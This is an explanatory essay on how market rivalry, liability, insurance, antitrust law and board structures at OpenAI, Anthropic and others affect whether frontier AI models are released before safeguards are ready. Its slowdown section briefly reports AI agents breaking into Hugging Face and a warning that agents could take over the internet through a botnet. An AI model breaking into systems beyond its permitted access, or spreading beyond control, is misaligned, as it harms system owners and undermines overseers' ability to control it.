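The opposing argument is that customers can punish a careless developer only if they can switch to another one. The threat of switching works when customers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one and are themselves the people at risk. A fraudster, for example, puts other people at risk and won't leave a developer whose model is good at fraud.

Another premise is that a dominant developer gains political influence. A government that depends on one company's models will hesitate to suspend them. Trout lists the prospect of a government rescue among the things that make a company less cautious by limiting its losses. A company has more reason to expect a rescue if nobody else can do its work. But several developers can also gain political influence by lobbying together.

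Having several developers also avoids a single point of failure, but only if their models differ. If ten developers build on the same open-weight model, their systems share its faults.

Rivalry may also spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he told them to say so to the companies they had turned down, and that those companies then "almost without fail" took more interest in the practice. A monopolist would face no such pressure. However, Amodei is describing his own strategy, and he concedes that a company influences others more when it leads the field and that leading also speeds the field up.

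*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) blames concentration itself for weak safeguards. It argues that developers expect the winner to take nearly the whole market, which tempts them to test too little and under-report risks. This argument is about the race towards monopoly, so if it is right, the worst period for safety comes while several companies still think they can win. The paper presents no measurements of this effect. It recommends software that sends each request to the most suitable model, and several of its authors work at Martian, which sells such software.

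### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument about rivalry mathematically. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

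A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* is how much skill matters. When *μ* is large, the teams usually differ so much in ability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

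The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams start at safety level *s*, and one of them cuts its precautions by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. That makes the expected cost *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance at

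*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

and if *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

Extra teams increase the danger because a team in a crowded field is unlikely to win, so it loses little by making its own victory more dangerous. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 in a two-team race and *s* = 0.2 in a five-team race, which raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 80%.

Knowledge changes the calculation. A team that knows only its own capability takes precautions if it is strong and gambles if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader needs only to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it is careful when its lead is long and reckless when the race is close. For *μ* = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

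| Teams | Enmity *e* | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger in every column, but adding teams can make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five is seldom weak.

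These results rest on three strong assumptions. The first is that the race has a single winner and ends when somebody wins, but several developers now sell frontier models at once and a lead lasts months. The second is that precautions always slow development, though some also make a product more reliable and easier to sell. The third is that a disaster ends the race for everyone, which rules out learning from a smaller failure and fixing the AI model. In practice, each of these differences weakens the pressure to skimp on precautions.

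The model also leaves out harm to bystanders. It assumes that every team suffers fully from any disaster it causes, and a lone team would choose complete safety because it would gain nothing by hurrying. All of its danger therefore comes from rivalry, and the model cannot show how a monopolist would treat harms to other people.

Later models qualify the result about the number of teams. *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2020) models teams deciding whether to enter a race that requires heavy spending on research. Only the most competitive teams enter, so the number of racers is unlikely ever to be large. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models teams choosing between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. In this model, private and public interests conflict only under certain combinations of risk and timing. In some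 long races, society does better when teams take more risks, because the benefits of faster progress outweigh the expected harm.

### A game with two firms

An invented example can include the bystanders. Two firms share a market worth 100, and each chooses whether to test its new model or ship it untested. Testing costs 5. Shipping untested causes expected losses of 10 to the firm and 60 to outsiders. If only one firm ships untested, it reaches customers first and takes 80 of the market. Each firm's payoff is then:

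| | Rival tests | Rival ships untested |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 50 − 5 = 45 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| Firm ships untested | 80 − 10 = 70 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

Each firm earns more by shipping, whatever its rival does, so both ship and earn 40 each. If both had tested, each would have earned 45, and outsiders would have avoided expected losses of 120.

A monopolist facing the same costs would test, because it would earn 100 − 5 = 95 by testing and 100 − 10 = 90 by shipping without testing. If its own expected loss from shipping untested were only 2, perhaps because its customers cannot leave, it would earn 98 by shipping and 95 by testing. It would then ship, and outsiders would still lose 60. Removing the rival therefore helps only if the firm's own expected loss from shipping untested is greater than the cost of testing.

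Now suppose that a firm that ships must bear the whole loss of 70. If only one firm ships, it earns 80 − 70 = 10 instead of 45. If both ship, each loses 20 instead of earning 15. Both firms therefore test, even though they still compete.

Rivalry and externality are therefore separate causes of untested releases, and either can be enough on its own. Rivalry raises the expected loss needed to make a firm test. The monopolist tests if it expects to lose more than 5 by shipping untested, while each of the two competitors tests only if it expects to lose more than 35. The externality reduces the firm's own loss from 70 to 10. If the total loss from an untested release were 30 and fell entirely on the shipper, a monopolist would test but both competitors would ship without testing.

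The firms in the game rush because a firm that ships early alone takes 80 of the market. Both firms test if enough customers wait for the tested model that the early firm's share stays below 55. More competition can then improve safety, but only for harms that customers notice and care about.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes to others, so it addresses the externality but not rivalry. Trout doubts that liability is enough mainly because a company can be judgment-proof, meaning that it owns too little to pay for the worst accidents. For example, an expected loss of 70 might be a 1% chance of causing 7,000 of harm. A company with assets of 1,000 cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only 10, even if a court would hold it liable for all the harm.

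Insurance could close that gap. An insurer that covers the full 7,000 has to charge about 70 for an untested model, plus its own costs, and could charge much less for a tested one. The developer then has a reason to test before any accident happens. But the insurer must be able to tell which models are well tested. If it charges every developer the same, insurance creates moral hazard and makes things worse, because the developer no longer risks even its own 1,000.

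Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers, because market forces already discourage many defects that harm customers. In other industries, some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research. Others have rewarded superficial compliance or underpriced risks to gain market share, so competition between insurers can also weaken incentives for safety.

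The proposed remedy is a narrow legal requirement for developers to carry catastrophe insurance, with one specialised insurer covering the few major developers. Ideally, this would be a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers, so that each developer would help pay for its rivals' accidents and have a reason to insist that they take precautions. Trout would bar developers from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that a single company sets up to cover itself. The scheme would need the number of developers to be small and would tie them together financially, so it accepts concentration and tries to use it to encourage precautions.

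### The September 2026 call to slow down

The firms in the game could also agree to test. Each would earn 45 instead of 40, but either could earn 70 by breaking the agreement while the other kept it. Frontier developers face the same problem when they promise to slow down together.

In September, Amodei (2026) called for such a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI had begun to speed up the work of building its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Training would continue under the plan, but companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement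 with authoritarian states.

Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI were among the supporters, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Musk also proposed having OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese developers test one another's models before release. OpenAI backed a House bill to require outside evaluators, and three developers were already discussing an industry standards body.

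Rivals' tests would reveal more than a company's own, since a rival gains from finding faults. But the rival could also use its access to learn how the model works, or exaggerate minor faults to delay a competitor. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find.

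A company risks little by endorsing a slower pace. Developers could do so because they feel trapped in a race they would like to leave, or because they are ahead and want to protect their position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry can restrain itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei had compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties.

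An action that sets a company back is better evidence of sincerity than a joint statement, and Anthropic later delayed a training run on its own. The White House accord that six AI companies signed on 29 September committed them to less than that. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

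### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

US antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. An agreement to delay releasing better models could count as restricting output, whatever its motive. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Safety is a weak defence for such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, leaving that question to Congress.

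Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally agreed to slow AI development, harming paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The companies' public support for the same idea doesn't by itself prove an agreement, because each could have decided on its own to speak. But the case gives their lawyers a reason to keep them from discussing release dates with each other.

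Other joint work carries much less legal risk than a joint pause, because a pause directly affects what customers can buy. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, sharing safety methods and pooling computing power for tests. Anthropic and OpenAI ran a trial evaluation of each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, announced an information-sharing agreement that March.

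Felstead argues that fear of a lawsuit can deter even lawful cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows, and that year the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Clearer guidance would take little effort. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. By November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, had asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection or fits within existing law.

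The companies asked Congress and regulators not just for guidance but for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and say that safety talks can go ahead without an exemption.

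The game supports some of this suspicion. When each firm loses 10 from careless shipping, both gain from an agreement to test. When each loses only 2, each earns 48 if both ship and 45 if both test, so firms free to coordinate would have no reason to agree on testing and might agree on prices instead. An exemption therefore helps with dangers the companies fear, such as losing control of a model, but does little for harms that fall on others. A law requiring every developer to wait would cover both, and companies wouldn't need an antitrust exemption to obey it.

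### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal directly addresses the problem of safeguards falling behind, since developers could not advance capability past a limit without adequate safeguards.

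Such a limit needs a measure that competing developers trust. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four probability has a perplexity of 4, and a lower score means better prediction. Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute and compare results if they use the same text and count words in the same way.

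Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. That can make a model much better at hacking or running long projects without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could obey the limit while its models became more dangerous.

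These objections apply more to the measure than to the idea of a limit. A set of tests covering hacking, biology and AI research would track the dangers more closely, but developers would have to keep replacing tests as models mastered them. Each developer would also favour tests on which its own models did badly, since a low score leaves more room below the limit.

Publishing capability figures could also intensify the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is often more likely when teams know one another's capabilities. An agreement can offset this risk if it stops teams from cutting safety to get ahead, but they then need the figures to check that everyone complies. If nobody enforced the limit, developers would still learn one another's capabilities but would not be restrained.

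A limit among American companies also leaves out their Chinese rivals. Moonshot trails American developers by three months, so if they waited much longer than that and Moonshot did not, Moonshot could take the lead.

### Evidence from AI and other markets

There is little direct evidence on whether market structure affects AI safeguards, because there is only one frontier market to observe. The Future of Life Institute's safety grades differ widely between developers, but these developers all face the same competitors, so the number of competitors can't explain the differences. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The number of language-model developers grew about fivefold in little over two years while attacks on safeguards became less successful, which counts against the idea that more developers always means weaker protection. But engineers also learned better defences, and most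 of the new developers were not close rivals of the leaders.

Other industries offer better comparisons because they have many local markets with different numbers of competitors. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) studied a 2006 reform that let patients in England choose their hospital while prices stayed fixed. Death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues, 2013) found the opposite effect among vehicle inspection stations in New York State, where stations with more local competitors passed more cars on emissions tests.

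The difference between hospitals and inspection stations fits the game. Patients choose a hospital partly to stay alive, whereas drivers want their cars to pass inspection, and other people breathe the exhaust. A frontier developer is like the hospital when its model gives a customer bad medical advice, and like the inspection station when a customer uses the model to attack someone else.

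## What investors can demand of a frontier developer

The claim that safeguards trail deployment depends on frontier developers answering to owners who gain from early release. Owners can press a company legally, by voting out its directors or suing them, or financially, by refusing to invest more. Outside investors in OpenAI and Anthropic have little legal power because they can't elect a majority of either board, and both companies have a legal form that lets directors put safety ahead of profit. Investors have more financial influence, and financial pressure also affects founders and staff, who own shares.

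### What the law asks of directors

Shareholder primacy is the doctrine that directors should manage a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Delaware law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its plainest statement of the doctrine is *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 judgment about the classified-advertising site Craigslist. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled Craigslist and ran it largely as a community service, with most advertisements free. eBay owned 28.4% of the shares and had started a competing site. Newmark and Buckmaster responded by adopting a "poison pill", a plan to dilute eBay's stake if it bought more shares. They argued that the plan protected Craigslist's culture. The court struck it down, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation must promote its value for the shareholders.

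The court did not, however, order Craigslist to charge for more advertisements. Under the business judgment rule, judges rarely interfere with ordinary business decisions. They presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that a decision served the company. A shareholder must disprove one of these to overturn the decision.

Suppose a board delays a model by a month and gives up $1 billion in sales because it sees a 2% chance that immediate release would cost the company $60 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The delay saves an expected $1.2 billion, so it serves the shareholders. An investor might put the chance at 1%, which would make the delay a mistake, but a court would not recalculate the odds. The rule would equally protect directors who believed the 1% figure and released the model at once.

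Shareholder primacy therefore matters most when directors openly give up shareholders' money for somebody else's benefit, or when they sell the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Gadinis argues that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate.

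### What a public benefit corporation must balance

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

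The statute does not specify how much weight directors must give each of these interests, so it permits caution but does not require it. It protects any decision that directors make on good information and without a conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. If two investors sued over the same model, one because the board delayed it and lost sales, and the other because the board released it too early and endangered the public, each would have to show that no sensible director could have made that choice. Both would probably lose.

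Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company can bring such a suit. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives Anthropic's closing price on 20 November as $88.91, so about 22,500 shares were enough, whereas a 2% stake would have cost roughly $30 billion. The listing therefore gave many more people the right to sue Anthropic's directors over the balance they strike. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the 2% threshold still applies there.

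People who own no shares cannot enforce the balance. If an AI agent emptied someone's bank account, the victim could sue for the loss under ordinary law but could not argue that the board had weighed safety too lightly.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and offer little guidance. But because OpenAI and Anthropic have this legal form, neither can say that the law forced it to release a model for the shareholders' sake.

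### Pressure through money

An investor without a vote can still attach conditions to funding. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts Anthropic published with its prospectus let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets. A developer close to missing such a target has a reason to release a model this quarter rather than next, even if the investor doesn't ask it to.

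Broadcom, which leases computing equipment to Anthropic, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a breach period. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate adds $400 million a year. Terms like these are common in lending and contain nothing about model releases, but they make it more expensive for a company to fall behind on its obligations.

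This kind of leverage shrinks once the investor has paid. When Anthropic listed, Google bought about $10 billion of its shares, which Zinner explains halved Google's remaining conditional commitment of $20 billion. Zinner also cautions that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale of shares alongside it. At the third quarter's rate of sales, a two-month delay to a model that would have raised revenue by 10% would have cost the company about $1.1 billion. One such delay would not threaten Anthropic, but repeated delays might, because it has committed to computing bills that only continued growth can cover.

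The share price also affects the people who make release decisions. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $21 billion at the November price. A 5% fall would cost each of them about $1.1 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so about $210 million of that loss would be personal and the rest would reduce their gifts to charity. Employees who hold shares also benefit from a high price, and many have made no such pledge.

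Investors have usually accepted founder control, partly because it has paid well. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with more than one class of shares outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures do not prove that extra votes raise returns, because strong founders may be better able to insist on them.

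### OpenAI's Foundation and safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm to raise money. In October 2025 it converted that arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the shares, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That stake would not give it a majority in an ordinary shareholder vote, but it controls the company through its right to appoint and remove every director. OpenAI confirmed that right in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, who oversees charities in the state.

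The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. This is much stricter than the balancing that Delaware law requires of a PBC. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

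Most releases, however, don't need the committee's consent. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards. Then chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. An approved release goes ahead unless the committee steps in.

The Foundation's directors may also find it hard to be impartial, because many of them sit on the company's board too. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. So does the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

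The Foundation would keep its financial interest in OpenAI even if the two had separate boards. If OpenAI's value rose by $100 billion, the Foundation's stake would gain $26 billion, which the Foundation could spend on charitable work. A Foundation director with no shares and no seat on the company's board would therefore still have a legitimate reason to welcome a profitable release.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and investors

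Anthropic separates ownership from control with five classes of shares, which the Form S-1 describes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
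| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

By Zinner's figures, Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic but have no general vote. Public investors can vote, but they will lose whenever the founders vote together against them. Anthropic warns buyers in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Selling more shares won't weaken the founders' control, because their single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* attributes the supervoting plan to a wish to insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

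The general vote fills three of Anthropic's seven board seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees manage it for an aim instead of for named beneficiaries. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes rules meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Unlike OpenAI's Foundation, the trust does not gain financially when the company does. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reported that the trust could then elect one of five directors and would gain two more seats as time passed or the company raised more money.

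Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their successors. Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026. The trustees came from global health, national security policy, central banking and physics, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people, and noted that the founders helped pick the initial trustees.

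A trust with the right to elect most of a board can lack a majority when one of its seats is empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops found in October that one of the trust's four seats was empty. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and under the charter at the time, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trustees could have restored the trust's majority by filling the seat, which had been empty since May.

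### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic has changed the rules for overriding the trust at least twice. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, on the site AI Lab Watch, quotes an early charter that let shareholders alter the trust's powers with 85% of the votes, or with separate approvals from the founders and several groups of investors. The change also required approval from three-quarters of the board. A large enough bloc of investors could therefore have helped dismantle the trust.

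According to loops, by October 2026 the charter offered no way to bypass the trust without its consent, but loops suspected that the trust's unpublished agreement did. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, also criticized the secrecy of the rules governing such a powerful body. Anthropic published the trust agreement four days later with its prospectus.

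Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic has moved the power to overrule the trust from investors to insiders. That protects the trust from a fund that wants faster releases, but much less from executives who want them. Employees lose their Class E shares if they join a rival, as Rijo notes, and managers decide who works at the company. An employee vote is therefore a weaker check on the founders than a vote by people whose jobs don't depend on the founders.

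The founders' power depends on their staying together. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which gives public investors influence. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that shareholders could not replace all the directors they elect in a single year.

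### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each, and together they have a narrow majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way, with a larger majority. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is part of SpaceX. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), another Reuters report, notes that SpaceX's 2026 listing concentrated power in Musk.

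None of these companies has a trust or foundation with the power to choose directors. A founder can impose either caution or speed without asking anyone. Outside shareholders can ask questions at the annual meeting and sell their shares.

Outside investors sometimes want more safeguards rather than more speed. Activist shareholders at Meta, for example, tried for years to raise policy issues at annual meetings, but the company pushed back, and founder control protected it from their demands. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety.

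Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. Delaying one model costs them a small part of their revenue, so they can wait more easily than a company that sells little except models. But if they believe a rival's chatbot threatens their advertising revenue, they may feel more pressure to release models than their model sales alone would create.

### A profitable model that safety staff want to delay

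Suppose a developer has a model ready that would earn $500 million a month. Its safety staff have found that the model sometimes helps users break into computer networks, and they ask for three months to fix it. The executives expect to lose $1.5 billion by waiting and want to release the model now.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The chief executive or a delegate | Executives, under the board's supervision | Executives |
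| Who can stop the release | The Foundation's safety committee | A majority of the board | The board or a controlling founder |
| Who can overrule that | The Foundation's board, by changing the committee | The trust, by replacing directors; founders and staff can overrule the trust | The founder, by replacing directors |
| Who outside would know | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps nobody, unless a director leaves | Perhaps nobody, unless a director leaves |

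At OpenAI, the staff would take their findings to the Safety Advisory Group. If Altman rejected the group's advice, the safety committee could halt the release without showing that the model had breached a threshold. Investors could not overrule the committee. The Foundation's directors could replace the committee's members, but California's attorney general might then ask whether OpenAI was complying with the memorandum.

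It is less clear who has final authority at Anthropic. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires executives to defer to the board on a dangerous release. A board majority could still order a delay, and the board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of two of the trust's directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trustees could not order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic states in the prospectus that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could only advise, or replace directors who refused to act.

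Replacing directors takes longer than the afternoon needed to release a model, so the trustees would need to hear about the dispute early. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to notify the trustees before some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Selling access to a model is not a transfer, so in an ordinary release the trustees might learn of the staff's objection only if a director or an employee told them.

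The $1.5 billion would influence everyone in this chain except, in principle, the trustees. At Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX, nobody in the chain has a legal duty to consider anything beyond the company's interests, though directors could justify the delay as a way to avoid lawsuits.

Outsiders would probably not hear of the dispute at any of these companies. US rules require a listed company to report a director's departure within four business days and, if the director resigned over a disagreement, to describe it. If the trust removed an Anthropic director over the release, investors would at least see that the director had left. Private companies have no such duty. Stokel-Walker quotes Aprill's complaint that it is hard to know how well a company like OpenAI is governed because it need not disclose much. Outsiders would otherwise have to learn of the dispute from an employee who spoke out,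 with whatever protection state whistleblower laws provide.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. At the time, a nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors had no vote on its members. Four days later, Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

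Employees did the most to reverse the decision. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but its offer made the threat believable. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Both the sale and loyalty to Altman gave employees reason to sign, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

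The crisis shows that a board can have full legal control and still lose to people who can take the company's value elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about how a dispute over safety would end. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to the dismissal, and the directors gave staff almost no explanation. Employees might have reacted differently if the board had published test results showing that a model was dangerous.

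OpenAI's safety committee can now halt a single release without dismissing anyone, which gives staff much less cause to revolt. Anthropic's structure would be more exposed to a similar crisis. Four directors elected by the trust could dismiss Amodei, but if Mowshowitz's reading is right, the founders and employees could then overrule the trust through a formal procedure, whereas OpenAI's leaders and staff prevailed by threatening to resign.

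### Dismissals and resignations in autumn 2026

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

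The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern, and a company can enforce a fair rule more strictly against people who annoy its managers. The messages to METR, the text of the rule and OpenAI's treatment of similar breaches by other staff would help settle the matter. Neither account describes investors playing a role, so the dismissals are evidence of management's power over staff, not of shareholder pressure.

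Dismissals matter for release decisions, whatever the reason for them, because the safety committee and the Foundation depend on employees to tell them what is wrong with a model. If researchers conclude that a careless message to an outside evaluator can get them fired, some will raise fewer concerns, and the committee will have fewer grounds for using its power to halt a release.

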